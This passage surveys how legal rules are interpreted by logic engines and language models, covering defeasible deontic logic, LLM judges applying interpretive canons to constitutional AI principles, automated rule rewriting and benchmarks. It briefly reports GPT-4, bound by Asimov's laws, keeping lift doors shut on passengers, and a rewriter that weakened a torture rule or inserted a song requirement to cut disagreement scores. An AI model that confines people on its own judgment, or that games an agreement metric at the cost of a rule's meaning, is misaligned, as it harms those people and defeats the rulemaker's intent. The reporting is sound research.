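A system that has found a tie must also decide what to do with the rules that depend on it. In *Deontic Ambiguities in Legal Reasoning*, Governatori and Rotolo (2023) study this problem for conflicts between duties. They call a statement p deontically ambiguous if one chain of reasoning supports Op, another supports O¬p, and the superiority relation does not resolve the conflict.

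Either chain can have several steps, so the clash may not be obvious from reading the rules. In one example, a pregnant woman is in prison in a country that she entered illegally. The rules imply that the birth ought to take place in jail, hence in that country, which makes the baby a citizen. Another rule says that illegal immigrants ought not to be citizens. (The encoding has no variables, so it runs the mother's citizenship together with the baby's, and some of the conflict comes from that.)

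Ambiguity blocking confines the doubt to the disputed statement and reasons on from there. Ambiguity propagation carries the doubt into everything that depends on it. Governatori and Rotolo explain the difference with the case that Batsakis and his co-authors also encoded, of a defendant and two equally reliable pieces of evidence:

```
r1: evidence_1 ⇒ responsible
r2: evidence_2 ⇒ ¬responsible
r3: responsible ⇒ guilty
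r4: ⇒ ¬guilty
r5: ¬guilty ⇒ compensation
r6: ⇒ ¬compensation

r3 > r4
r5 > r6
```

Rule r4 is the presumption of innocence, and r5 compensates people for a wrongful accusation. With ambiguity blocking, the software reasons like this:

```
1. responsible fails     r1 and r2 are tied
2. ¬guilty               by r4, because r3 lacks its condition
3. compensation          by r5, which outranks r6
```

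Ambiguity propagation makes it easier to attack a conclusion. A rule can block another even if its own condition is only "supported", meaning there is an argument for the condition and no stronger one against it. Rule r1 supports `responsible`, so r3 can still block r4, which it outranks, and the software can no longer derive `¬guilty`. The ambiguity then spreads to compensation, where r5 and r6 block each other's conclusions in the same way, and the software derives nothing. This is why SPINdle's answer depended on a setting.

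Neither answer is satisfactory. A court can't leave the verdict blank, but evenly balanced evidence doesn't show that the accusation was wrongful. Governatori and Rotolo want blocking for the verdict and propagation for the compensation, so they let the encoder attach a label to a single condition:

```
r5: +δ ¬guilty ⇒ compensation
```

The label +δ means "proved even when doubts propagate", and +∂ means "proved when doubts are blocked". If the rest of the encoding uses blocking, the defendant is not guilty under r4. Rule r5 fails because `¬guilty` doesn't meet the higher standard, +δ, and r6 then denies compensation.

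This example has a simpler repair if the law compensates people who were wrongly accused. The encoder could make `¬responsible` the condition of r5, and plain blocking would then give the same two results without any labels. If the law instead compensates everyone whom a court finds not guilty, the label would deny compensation that the law grants. Someone therefore has to read the compensation law before choosing either encoding.

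Governatori and Rotolo also report a link to standards of proof, which Governatori had argued for in earlier work. Ambiguity propagation corresponds to proof beyond reasonable doubt, since any unresolved doubt along the way prevents the conclusion. Ambiguity blocking corresponds to the preponderance of the evidence, the lower standard usual in civil cases. The comparison captures how demanding each mode is, but it doesn't fit the example well. Taken literally, it would require acquitted people to prove their innocence beyond reasonable doubt to get compensation, a higher standard than most claims for money require.

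### When a tie could make somebody a criminal

In 2019 the Italian government banned the Sea-Watch 3, a charity's ship carrying migrants rescued at sea, from its ports and waters. After a two-week standoff the captain, Carola Rackete, entered the port of Lampedusa to complete the rescue, and the police arrested her. She argued that the international law of the sea required her to enter. A judge later agreed and ordered her release, holding that international law prevailed over the ban.

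Governatori and Rotolo imagine that nothing ranks the two laws, then add an invented offence:

```
r1: endangered_migrants, seawatch3 ⇒O rescue
r2: banned_ngo ⇒O ¬rescue
r3: force_rescue, P ¬rescue ⇒c offence
r4: offence ⇒O imprisonment
```

Under r3, an official who forces the charity to carry out a rescue commits a crime if the charity was permitted to refrain. Because r1 and r2 are tied, the software can derive neither a duty to rescue nor a duty to refrain. Criminal law normally permits whatever it does not forbid, so the charity has a weak permission to do either. The permission to rescue protects the captain, but the permission to refrain meets the condition in r3, so the official goes to prison even though no law said that the charity could refrain.

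Both results come from the principle of legality. Under this principle, only the law can create crimes and penalties, and courts must construe offences strictly and never extend them by analogy. Together these requirements produce the general permission that helps the captain. According to Governatori and Rotolo, the principle also requires courts to resolve doubts in favour of the accused, which includes the official. So the system needs blocking to preserve people's freedom when the law is unclear, and propagation to keep an unclear law from becoming part of the basis for punishing someone.

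They call a weak permission "afflictive" if a penalty depends on it, and they rule out such permissions. In the annotated version, r3 requires `+δ P ¬rescue`. The tie doesn't satisfy that requirement, so the official is not found guilty. They then add a rule, ranked above r1, that expressly permits the charity to refrain from rescuing in a storm. In a storm, the permission is therefore strong, and an official who forces a rescue is guilty.

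Under the last rule in the example, minors are not punishable for the offence. Because this rule helps the accused, it requires only `+∂ offence`, the easier standard. Using an easier standard here is sensible, but the label has no effect in this example because the only rule that can establish the offence already requires `+δ`.

A lawyer might also object that the principle, as Governatori and Rotolo state it, resolves doubts about *evidence* in favour of the accused. The doubt in the example is about which law prevails, not about what happened at sea. Strict construction, which they list separately, therefore seems a better basis for their result.

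### The robot gets in on Monday and is turned away on Tuesday

Suppose that the delivery robot slips into the park on Monday, and that on Tuesday the keeper stops it at the gate and the lunch goes cold. The council wants its 50 dollars. The owner wants damages under another bylaw, which compensates anyone whom the keeper turns away without a legal ground. Leaving ambulances aside, the new rules are:

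```
i1: robot ⇒c vehicle        ordinary meaning
i2: robot ⇒c ¬vehicle       the canon about lists

b1: vehicle ⇒c banned
b2: ⇒c ¬banned              what nothing forbids is allowed
d1: turned_away, +δ ¬banned ⇒c damages_due
d2: ⇒c ¬damages_due

b1 > b2
d1 > d2
```

No fee is due for Monday, because the duty to pay depends on `vehicle`, which neither mode can prove. For Tuesday, blocking alone would derive `¬banned` and make the council pay for enforcing a ban that may well cover the robot. The label in d1 prevents this. The software can't show `¬banned` to the higher standard, so d2 applies and the owner gets nothing. Both disputes now have definite answers, even though the encoding still contains two defensible readings of "vehicle".

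The labels could guide the robot as well as the court. The robot's maker could set how much legal risk it takes by choosing what it must prove before entering. The robot will drive in if it needs only `+∂ ¬banned`, but it will go around if it needs `+δ ¬banned`.

### Turning doubt into a decision

In both disputes, the side asking for money lost. Courts have older devices that produce results like this, and each can be programmed. A good test of whether a device keeps the ambiguity open is whether a later case about an identical robot could still be decided the other way. If it couldn't, the device has settled what "vehicle" means as well as who wins.

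**Burden of proof.** A judge who doesn't know what happened still has to give judgment, so the law says which party loses if a fact remains unproved. The Japanese computer scientist Ken Satoh built this into PROLEG, a system that separates general rules from exceptions. The ambulance's case could look like this:

```
owes_fee ⇐ entered, vehicle.
exception(owes_fee, emergency_call).
```

The council has to prove the conditions of the general rule, and the driver has to prove the exception. PROLEG rules translate directly into Prolog, here as `owes_fee :- entered, vehicle, not emergency_call`. The first program for the park bylaw handled exceptions in essentially the same way, but in PROLEG the encoder decides whether a condition belongs in the general rule or the exception by asking who must prove it. If nobody can show whether the ambulance was on a call, its driver owes the fee. This settles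 only that case, because the next driver can use a call log to prove the exception.

The device works badly for the robot. Everyone agrees about its size, wheels and motor, so more evidence won't help. As Sartor notes, burdens of proof don't usually apply to questions of interpretation. If the encoder nevertheless treats `vehicle` as a fact that the council has failed to prove, the program permanently adopts the narrow reading, and no delivery robot will owe the fee, even though the output looks like a failure of proof.

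The rule of lenity applies to interpretation, at least for criminal penalties. Defeasible deontic logic is already lenient in a sense, because it derives no duty from a tie, whether or not the law is criminal. An explicit rule of lenity matters only if something else in the encoding, such as a cautious default, would make the robot pay.

An encoder can attach lenity to the word "vehicle" or to the penalty. If it is attached to the word, the system concludes that the robot is not a vehicle, and no other rule about vehicles covers the robot either, including rules on insurance or lights that carry no penalty. Attaching it to the penalty cancels the $50 but leaves the meaning of the word open, so the keeper could still argue for turning robots away. Courts often apply lenity to the word. When the Supreme Court reversed McBoyle's conviction, it decided that the statute did not cover airplanes,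 which settled the matter for later pilots as well.

A default rule supplies an answer until someone with authority replaces it. Prolog treats whatever it can't prove as false, a default that few users would notice. An explicit default, such as "treat delivery robots as vehicles until the council or a court decides", is easier to challenge. The encoder can give it the lowest rank, so that any ruling defeats it.

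Even a stated default can settle the law in practice. If every robot stays out of the park, no keeper fines one, no owner appeals and no court hears the question. A cautious default may therefore last longer than a permissive one, which produces disputes that a court could decide.

**Referral to a human.** For this, the system has to know when it faces a tie. Governatori and Rotolo's logic has another label, +σ, for statements that are merely supported, and it could serve as a trigger:

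```
ask: robot, +σ vehicle, +σ ¬vehicle ⇒O ask_keeper
```

The robot must ask only while both readings have support. Once someone ranks either reading, i1 or i2, above the other, the lower-ranked one loses its support and the robot stops asking.

Sartor points out that the law may allow, or even require, a competent decision-maker to choose among defensible readings on moral, economic or political grounds. If a high court does so, its precedent will usually make one reading justified and the others rejected. Such a ruling also changes the law's meaning, but the court makes it openly and as part of its job. A keeper who lets one robot through has decided much less. The software should therefore record whether each answer covers this trip, this robot or all robots. It can't determine whether the keeper has the authority to decide more than the one trip. But if the maker stores the keeper's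 "yes" and sends it to the whole fleet, the keeper has unknowingly settled the meaning of "vehicle" for every robot in it.

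## Do language models apply canons consistently and well?

An engineer who doesn't want to encode the park bylaw could give it to a language model in plain English and let the model interpret it. Akman (2024), in *Reading law with ChatGPT*, tried something similar with the free version of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. One prompt described a park sign that bans wheeled vehicles but lets people walk bicycles and baby carriages along the paths. ChatGPT said that Bob could not enter with his motorbike but that his daughter Claire could enter with her tricycle, on the grounds that a tricycle is a kind of bicycle.

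Akman went through 14 canons this way and judged ChatGPT exceptionally successful. The evidence is thin, though, because Akman graded the answers personally and took the examples from *Reading Law* (2012), a well-known handbook of canons by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner, which ChatGPT may have seen in training. ChatGPT also assumed the classification that decides the tricycle case, much as line `c4` did for the delivery robot. To find out whether another model would classify the tricycle the same way, researchers would have to test several models on many cases.

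### Fifty-six rules and five judges

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) examines rules for AI systems instead of statutes, using 56 from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in May 2023. In constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model compares two draft responses against a randomly chosen principle, and its verdicts become training data. If two models read a principle differently, their verdicts will push the model in training towards different behaviour.

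Anthropic had written the principles as instructions for choosing the better of two responses. He and colleagues turned each one into a requirement for a single response, such as "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment." They then drew 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT, and asked a panel of five judge models, which are language models used to decide whether conduct complies with a rule, whether the responses complied. All five were open models from 2024 and 2025 with 27 to 70 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3.3, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3). They had to answer yes or no and give a confidence score, without explanation.

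The judges first worked without guidance, then under each of 12 interpretive strategies. Under "Narrow", the judge applies the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose, which is roughly textualism. Under "Broad", it interprets the rule by what its designer wanted to achieve, even if that means departing from the text, which is roughly purposivism. The other ten strategies adapt canons from *Reading Law*. For example, under negative implication, a list excludes whatever it leaves out, and under the surplusage canon, every word must have some effect. The 12 strategies do not include *ejusdem generis* or the rule of lenity.

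### Measuring disagreement

He and colleagues measure disagreement with Shannon entropy, which rises as the answers split more evenly. If a share p of the judges answer yes, the entropy is:

`D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)`

For five judges, this gives:

```
3 to 2:  −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4  =  0.44 + 0.53  =  0.97 bits
4 to 1:  −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2  =  0.26 + 0.46  =  0.72 bits
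5 to 0:                                                   0 bits
```

A panel of five judges can produce only a few scores for a single conversation, so a figure such as 0.5 is always an average over many conversations. The measure doesn't show which way the judges agreed, so a rule scores zero whether every response breaks it or every response satisfies it.

### Where the judges disagreed

With no guidance, the judges disagreed on 20 of the 56 rules in more than half of the conversations tested. They disagreed most on a rule that a response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination. At least one judge dissented in 94 per cent of conversations, and the average entropy was 0.81. Together, these figures imply that the panel split three to two about half the time. For a rule on torture and a rule on freedom of thought, the judges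 disagreed in less than a quarter of conversations.

He and colleagues also gave one model, Qwen2.5, all 12 strategies in turn to see how much the choice of canon changes a single judge's answers. The equality rule was the most stable of the 56, with Qwen2.5 giving nearly the same answer whichever canon it used. The five models therefore disagree about this rule for some reason other than the canons on the list, most likely because most conversations have nothing to do with equality. If ChatGPT has just fixed somebody's spreadsheet formula, it is unclear whether the response "clearly recognized" a right to fair treatment, because the rule doesn't specify when it applies. Anthropic's original wording partly avoided this problem, because two spreadsheet answers would tie. The conversion to "Your response must" forces a yes or no, so it may have created part of the disagreement that the study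 measured.

To find each model's default, He and colleagues looked only at conversations where Narrow and Broad gave opposite answers, and checked which of the two matched the model's unguided answer. All five models leaned towards Broad on average. The lean was overwhelming for a rule about existential risks to humanity, but most models leaned the other way on a rule against offending non-western cultural traditions. A designer who gives a model no interpretive instruction has therefore still chosen one, without knowing which. ("Broad" here means reading by purpose, which can also make a rule cover less, as a child-safety aim did for the slow robot.)

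### Do canons reduce the disagreement?

He and colleagues tested the canons on all 5,000 conversations for only five of the 56 rules, those with the most initial disagreement. The table shows the average entropy for each rule with no canon and under the strategies that left the least and the most disagreement.

| The response must... | No canon | Least disagreement | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
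| recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (negative implication) | 0.79 (Narrow) |
| desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (surplusage) | 0.71 (three canons tie) |
| be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (negative implication) | 0.67 (omitted case) |
| avoid unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (Broad and harmonious reading) | 0.55 (negative implication) |
| show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 (harmonious reading) | 0.57 (consistent usage) |

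Most canons reduced disagreement about most of these rules, but none was consistently the best. Negative implication reduced disagreement the most for two rules and the least for a third. Neither textualism nor purposivism did better overall. Narrow left less disagreement than Broad about human control (0.50 against 0.66) but more about assumptions (0.47 against 0.40). Even with the best canon, the panel was still divided over equality in a large share of conversations.

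Canons can also create disagreement in cases where the panel had been unanimous. He and colleagues calculated a second score that subtracts this new disagreement from the disagreement a canon removes elsewhere. For the rule on humanity's benefit, only the surplusage canon scored above zero, although all 12 strategies lowered the simple average of disagreement. Both results are possible because the panel had rarely been unanimous about that rule, so the new disagreements barely affect the average.

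The canons may not explain the whole drop in entropy. The five rules tested were those on which unguided judges disagreed most. Disagreement therefore had more room to fall than to rise, and almost any change to the prompt would look helpful. The prompts with a canon also stated that rules often contain ambiguities the judge must resolve, and the unguided prompt did not. That statement may have had its own effect. The presumption of consistent usage, under which a repeated term keeps the same meaning, lowered entropy from 0.76 to 0.67 on the rule about humanity's benefit, which is one sentence with no repeated term. A control prompt with an irrelevant instruction of the same length would have shown how much of the drop came from the canon.

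Allowing fewer strategies can raise entropy, although He and colleagues argue that, in theory, it must leave entropy the same or lower. If four permitted readings say yes and one says no, the entropy is 0.72 bits. Ruling out three of the four yes readings leaves one of each, which raises the entropy to 1 bit. A designer who shortens the list of canons can therefore make a system less predictable by keeping the wrong ones.

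### Rewriting the rule instead

The other way to reduce disagreement is to change the text, as a legislature might amend an unclear statute. He et al. automated this for a different set of five rules. They replaced the earlier five judge models with Qwen2.5 alone, running it under each of the 12 strategies and treating it as 12 interpreters.

In one method, a smaller model receives the rule and three conversations on which the interpreters disagreed, then writes ten revisions of the rule. The judge applies each revision to a set of difficult conversations, where at least four of the 12 interpreters had dissented. The revision with the lowest entropy goes into the next round. The process stops when a round improves the average by less than 0.01, or after ten rounds.

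The second method trains the smaller model by reinforcement learning, with this reward:

`reward = 0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × (1 − edit distance)`

Edit distance counts how many characters changed, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Some penalty for rewriting is necessary, because otherwise the ideal rule would be "Any response complies", which nobody could disagree about. But counting characters protects meaning poorly, because inserting "not" after "must" reverses a rule and changes only four characters, including the space.

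These are the revisions that He and colleagues selected, with entropy measured on the 5,000 conversations:

| Original rule | Revised rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, property and similar rights | not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, religion and expression | contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
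| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The drops are large. With 12 interpreters, 0.413 is about what one dissenter in every conversation would produce, and 0.033 corresponds to one dissenter in every twelve or thirteen conversations. The drops show that one model became less sensitive to the choice of canon, but not whether five different models would also agree more about the new wording. The equality rule shows that sensitivity to canons and agreement between models can diverge completely.

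### A duty that disappeared

The revision in the first row of that table replaces a duty to act with a duty to refrain. Let d mean that a response discourages and opposes torture, and c that it promotes or condones it. The original rule is O d, and the revision is O¬c. The spreadsheet answer doesn't mention torture, so it breaks the original rule, read literally, but satisfies the revision. The same is true of a description of torture that neither condemns nor defends it.

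In standard deontic logic, the revision is weaker than the original. No response can both oppose torture (d) and condone it (c), so d implies ¬c, and by closure O d implies O¬c, but the reverse doesn't hold. The refiner kept one consequence of the old duty and dropped the duty itself. Two other rows of the table follow the same pattern, replacing "respect" with a ban on infringing or violating.

He and colleagues discuss this shift in meaning but reverse the two versions. They describe "must discourage and oppose" as the revised rule and a ban on promoting or condoning as the original, which makes the refiner seem to have added a duty to speak out. Their figure shows the opposite, as do the appendix's full list of the 56 rules and its list of revisions. The figure is almost certainly right. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the method, because a model trained on the revised rule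 would no longer have a duty to object to torture.

Seven people checked whether the revisions had substantially changed the meaning. Four or five of them accepted the weaker wording of the torture rule. All seven accepted a version from a differently trained refiner, which required the response to "explicitly condemn and firmly oppose" torture. He and colleagues still chose the weaker wording because they wanted the revision with the lowest entropy among those a majority had accepted.

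The method without reinforcement learning did much worse with the annotators, and a majority of them accepted only one of its five revisions. The method turned the rule about long-term risks to humanity into a requirement to include at least one original "song or rhyme" that promotes safety. This would reduce disagreement because anyone can tell whether a response contains a song.

Agreement among interpreters is therefore not evidence that they are being faithful to the rule. He and colleagues say as much in their limitations, where they note that refinement doesn't guarantee alignment with the rulemaker's intent. A single model can also be consistent and wrong. In 2024 they gave GPT-4 Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm through inaction, and put it in charge of a lift during a deadly epidemic. GPT-4 shut the doors on a couple who wanted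 to go to the lobby. (He and colleagues write that it eventually released them, but the transcript they print ends after 16 hours with the doors still closed and one passenger in tears.)

When the refiner rewrote the torture rule to raise a score, it also made a choice about what the rule should require. The choice is defensible, since nobody wants a chatbot to condemn torture while fixing a spreadsheet, and Anthropic may well have made the same one. Some rules are also vague on purpose, and a perfect score on one of those would mean that the refiner had removed something the drafter wanted.

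### Do models understand words as ordinary people do?

Researchers can test how well language models apply the canon of ordinary meaning by comparing their answers with people's. US federal judge Kevin Newsom has suggested asking language models instead of people. In a case about whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered work on an in-ground trampoline, he put the question to chatbots. He reasoned that their training data ranges from novels to comment threads, so they can predict how ordinary people use a word.

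Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested 15 models on 138 short insurance disputes. The models ranged from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023), and most were open models with up to 70 billion parameters. An earlier study had collected answers from more than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States, about 30 for each dispute. Each model got every dispute in nine wordings. The simplest asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no". Others swapped the order of the answers, or asked whether the model disagreed with the statement that the policyholder was not covered.

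In 2,061 of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute, the model gave both possible answers across the nine wordings of the question. This is a strict measure, because a single differing answer is enough to count, and the double negatives in the wordings would confuse many people too. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes, but to all nine in only five. Even without the four wordings that caused most of the inconsistency, the models overall gave the same answer to all the remaining wordings only a third of the time. Some smaller models' answers seemed barely affected by the question, and three models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes in the simplest wording.

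If a model's answer depends on how a question is worded, a party to a lawsuit could try different wordings until one produces the answer that party wants. A delivery company could do the same if its robot queries a model about whether the robot counts as a vehicle.

GPT-4 also came closest to the human answers. Its probabilities explained 60 per cent of the variation in how many people thought the policyholder was covered. With a cut-off that Purushothama and colleagues set using the human answers, GPT-4 predicted the majority view in 83 per cent of disputes, while always guessing "covered" would have been right in 61 per cent. One of its worst mistakes concerned a sculptor who filled a bathtub with paint. The tub cracked, and the paint damaged her walls. Her policy covered "Escape of Water" from an internal source. GPT-4 was strongly in favour of cover, but only 17 per cent of people agreed,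 presumably because paint isn't water. (The question had asked about the meaning of "internal source", which a bathtub arguably is, so GPT-4 may have answered the question too literally.)

Purushothama and colleagues describe a study by Martínez, who was more impressed by similar numbers. GPT-4 matched the majority of laypeople on 78 per cent of questions from decided US cases, and Martínez concluded that models can track ordinary usage at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to rely on a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and can't reliably indicate when. The comparison with courts is fair on accuracy, but a model's answer lacks a court's authority.

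Models' sensitivity to wording is probably shrinking. According to Purushothama and colleagues, a follow-up by Petersen and co-authors found that GPT-5 (2025) was fairly robust to changes of wording when it reasoned before answering, but its answers still didn't closely match human judgments. This would be awkward for a robot's maker, because a model that always gives the same answer looks trustworthy, and rewording the question no longer exposes its mistakes.

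Engel and McAdams (2024) asked GPT whether bicycles, skateboards and other objects count as vehicles under the "no vehicles in the park" rule, and found that its answers matched those of human respondents reasonably well. An encoder who needs to check the rule `om` might use answers like these instead of surveying local speakers.

### Recognising canons in judgments

A model that is to follow a canon should at least be able to recognise one. *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (Ringe, 2026) tested this on 28 decisions of the German Federal Constitutional Court. German lawyers traditionally recognise four canons, which look to a provision's wording, its place in the wider system of law, the legislature's intention and the provision's objective purpose. Four models from 2026 (DeepSeek-V4 in two sizes, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and MiniMax M3) had to decide whether a given sentence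 used a given canon to support a particular reading.

The task is harder than spotting keywords, because the same sentence can be a different kind of argument depending on what it supports. One decision mentions that section 46 of the election law refers to a "redetermination" of the result. This would be an argument from wording if the court were interpreting section 46, but the court used it to interpret section 37, which makes it an argument from the system.

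Ringe scored the models with F1, which combines the share of true examples a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Across two sets of prompts, the models averaged 83 on wording, 71 on objective purpose, 70 on the legislature's intention and 58 on system. They tended to rely on surface cues, labeling a passage as an argument from wording when it contained the German word for "wording" and as an argument from system when it mentioned any second provision.

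One doctoral researcher labelled all the data, and the final test had about 30 true examples of each canon, so the scores are rough. Ringe also used mostly small or inexpensive models and notes that the best closed models might do better. The ranking of the canons is still believable, because an argument from the system requires understanding how several provisions fit together. In the park bylaw, using clause 3, on ambulances, to interpret clause 1 was an argument of this kind.

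Stronger models did well on a related task. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, asked three people with legal training to classify 220 US Supreme Court opinions on 14 questions, including whether the opinion followed the text or the purpose behind it. They could choose either side or "hard to say", and any two of them gave the same answer 69 per cent of the time. Ten models from 2026, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with one another. On the question about text and purpose, one of the easier ones, agreement was above 75 per cent both among the humans and between the models and the humans.

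Every model also answered "hard to say" more often when the three annotators disagreed more about a question. This is encouraging for systems that refer ties to a human. But Zheng and colleagues tested the models on finished opinions, where a judge has already laid out the arguments. An agent at the park gate would have to notice a tie before anyone had argued about it.

### Deciding cases, and predicting them

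Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, had GPT-4o (2024) decide an entire appeal. They reused an experiment in which 31 US federal judges, and later 91 students, had ruled on a war crimes conviction. The original researchers had varied whether the precedent supported upholding or reversing the conviction, and whether the defendant was remorseful or contemptuous of the tribunal. The defendant's attitude should have made no legal difference. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations.

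The human judges were more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, and precedent had no statistically significant effect on them. GPT-4o, like the students, followed precedent rather than sympathy for the defendant. When precedent supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in 49 of 50 runs across sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants. Its stated reasons always matched its decision, but three of the 31 judges gave reasons that supported the opposite decision.

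Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o is a competent judge that applies precedent correctly, but their figures suggest a more modest claim. When the precedent called for reversal, GPT-4o became about 22 percentage points less likely to uphold the conviction, and still upheld it in roughly three-quarters of the runs. They mention a possible bias towards affirming. The precedents were persuasive, not binding, so this is less of an error than it might seem. Still, a judge who mostly affirms will appear to follow every precedent that supports affirming.

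The results also call for caution because GPT-4o worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment, which was too long for it to read. And 100 runs of one model are not comparable to a panel of 100 judges, since the runs share the same training and blind spots, though Posner and Saran got broadly similar results with other models.

The researchers also changed the instructions, telling GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. It still didn't treat the two defendants differently in any statistically significant way, but the effect of precedent disappeared. This is worrying for anyone who plans to add a canon to a prompt, because the addition may change how the model weighs other considerations.

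They also asked GPT-4o to predict how 25 federal judges would vote. It forecast 18 votes to uphold the conviction in three of the four combinations and 17 in the fourth, so its forecast barely changed with the precedent or the defendant. *Law-Following AI* suggests that an agent facing unclear law could predict what a court would decide, but on this evidence GPT-4o would have been little help with such predictions.

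Zheng and colleagues got far better results from newer models, but they think this was mostly memory. They gave the ten models the facts of 110 Supreme Court cases and the main legal question, and asked how an unnamed justice would answer it. The models' answers matched the Court's decision 91 per cent of the time. All the cases were decided by June 2025, so the models could have read about them in training. They could not have memorized the answer to a question about a newly invented kind of robot at the gate of a particular park.

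To test reasoning instead of memory, Zheng and colleagues added a profile of the justice's legal philosophy, which each model had compiled from the justice's earlier opinions. Half of the test questions concerned a justice who wrote for the Court and half a justice who dissented, so a model that always names the winning side scores 50 per cent. With the profile, the average score rose to 62 per cent. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 71 per cent, but GPT-5.6 Luna only 52. Accuracy on dissenters rose from 9 to 41 per cent, while accuracy on justices who wrote for the Court fell slightly. The models can evidently draw some conclusions from a profile such as "textualist, defers to precedent". However, they were still wrong about most dissenters, and knowing a justice's method of interpretation ought to help most when justices disagree.

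### How AI companies tell models to read their rules

The constitution that He and colleagues used was a list of separate principles. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a much longer document that includes the reasons for its guidance and instructions for interpreting it. Where the text is unclear, Claude should choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, judging by the text, Anthropic's explanations, its views on particular cases, and Claude's understanding of the company's broader intentions.

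A lawyer would recognise several canons in that instruction. It tells Claude to read the text as a whole and make its parts fit together, and it allows the drafter's explanations as evidence, much as a purposivist court might use records of legislative debates. It doesn't rank these canons, so if the plain words of a passage support one reading and Anthropic's explanation supports another, Claude has to decide which reading is more coherent.

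OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, takes a different approach. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, models should serve what people value and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of it. This approach is also purposive, but it treats the words of an instruction as the best evidence of what somebody wants unless there is reason to think otherwise. The word "ordinarily" leaves the model to decide when an exception applies. OpenAI's reason is that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

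Anthropic's instruction is mainly about how to read Anthropic's own document, while OpenAI's is mainly about how to read people's requests. Both companies have moved away from detailed rules and towards explaining their reasons, so the method of interpretation matters more than it did for the 2023 list.

He and colleagues' results give only a rough idea of how well such instructions might work, since they come from older models and one-sentence rules. Harmonious reading, the canon closest to Anthropic's instruction, reduced disagreement from 0.56 to 0.42 on the rule about caution, but only from 0.64 to 0.62 on the rule about preferring human control. Broad, the strategy closest to OpenAI's, left slightly more disagreement about the human control rule than giving the judges no guidance.

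## Can language models translate law into logic reliably?

If a language model's answer changes with the wording of the question, an engineer can ask the model to write the bylaw as a program instead of asking whether the delivery robot may enter the park. The model translates the bylaw and the facts of the case into a language such as Prolog. A solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of rules, then runs the code and returns an answer. It can also print a trace, a list of the rules it used.

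The same code gives the same answer every time, and a lawyer can inspect it line by line. If models translated well, they would also remove the main burden of encoding law, the hours people spend writing rules.

### What a solver catches

Solvers reject code they can't run, and some also detect contradictions. Z3, a widely used solver, checks whether a set of statements can all be true together. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents argue as prosecutor and defence. If they supply conflicting facts or incompatible statutes, Z3 returns the statements that conflict. In the park example, Z3 would flag a conflict if one agent said the ambulance was answering a call and the other said it was returning from lunch, but it couldn't determine which agent was right.

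One published example contains an error that a solver would catch and another that it would miss. In NLL2FR's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Translating Natural Legal Language* (2025), Governatori, Palmirani and Asif present a tool that translates LegalRuleML, the exchange format for legal rules, into defeasible deontic logic. The tool follows fixed steps and uses no language model, so a person still has to write the LegalRuleML file. They have not yet evaluated it on a body of law, but they demonstrate it on the Australian rules about "spent" convictions, which people no longer have to disclose. In the example, John shoplifted at 17 and didn't go to prison, so his conviction is spent after five years.

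Under one provision, a conviction can become spent if the offender got no prison sentence, or got one of no more than 30 months. The translator turns this "or" into two helper rules. In the printed code, the 30-month condition has a misplaced bracket, which would stop the program. It also has the first helper rule's label instead of the second's. That would leave the second rule with no conditions, and in defeasible logic a rule with no conditions always applies. Someone sentenced to ten years could then have a spent conviction once the waiting period ended. Both errors are probably typos, but a solver would report only the bracket.

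A language model can make the same kind of mistake with the park bylaw. If it writes `vehicle(X) if has_wheels(X)`, the code runs without errors but bans prams.

### DeonticBench

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole pipeline on 6,232 tasks. Strong models do well on many of them, so the main results come from a small, hard subset of each type of task.

| Type of task | Tasks | Hard subset | The model must work out |
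|---|---|---|---|
| US federal tax, amounts | 100 | 35 | how much tax someone owes |
| US federal tax, yes or no | 276 | 30 | whether a claim about the case is correct |
| Airline baggage | 300 | 80 | the total fee |
| Immigration appeals | 242 | 28 | whether the appeal succeeds |
| State housing law | 5,314 | 78 | the answer to a yes-or-no question |

Each model answered in three ways: directly, by writing Prolog without examples, and by writing Prolog after seeing worked examples. For amounts and fees, the score is the percentage of answers within a dollar of the correct one. For yes-or-no tasks, it is macro-F1, which averages performance on the two possible answers. A perfect score is 100, and guessing on yes-or-no tasks gets about 50 when the answers are evenly split.

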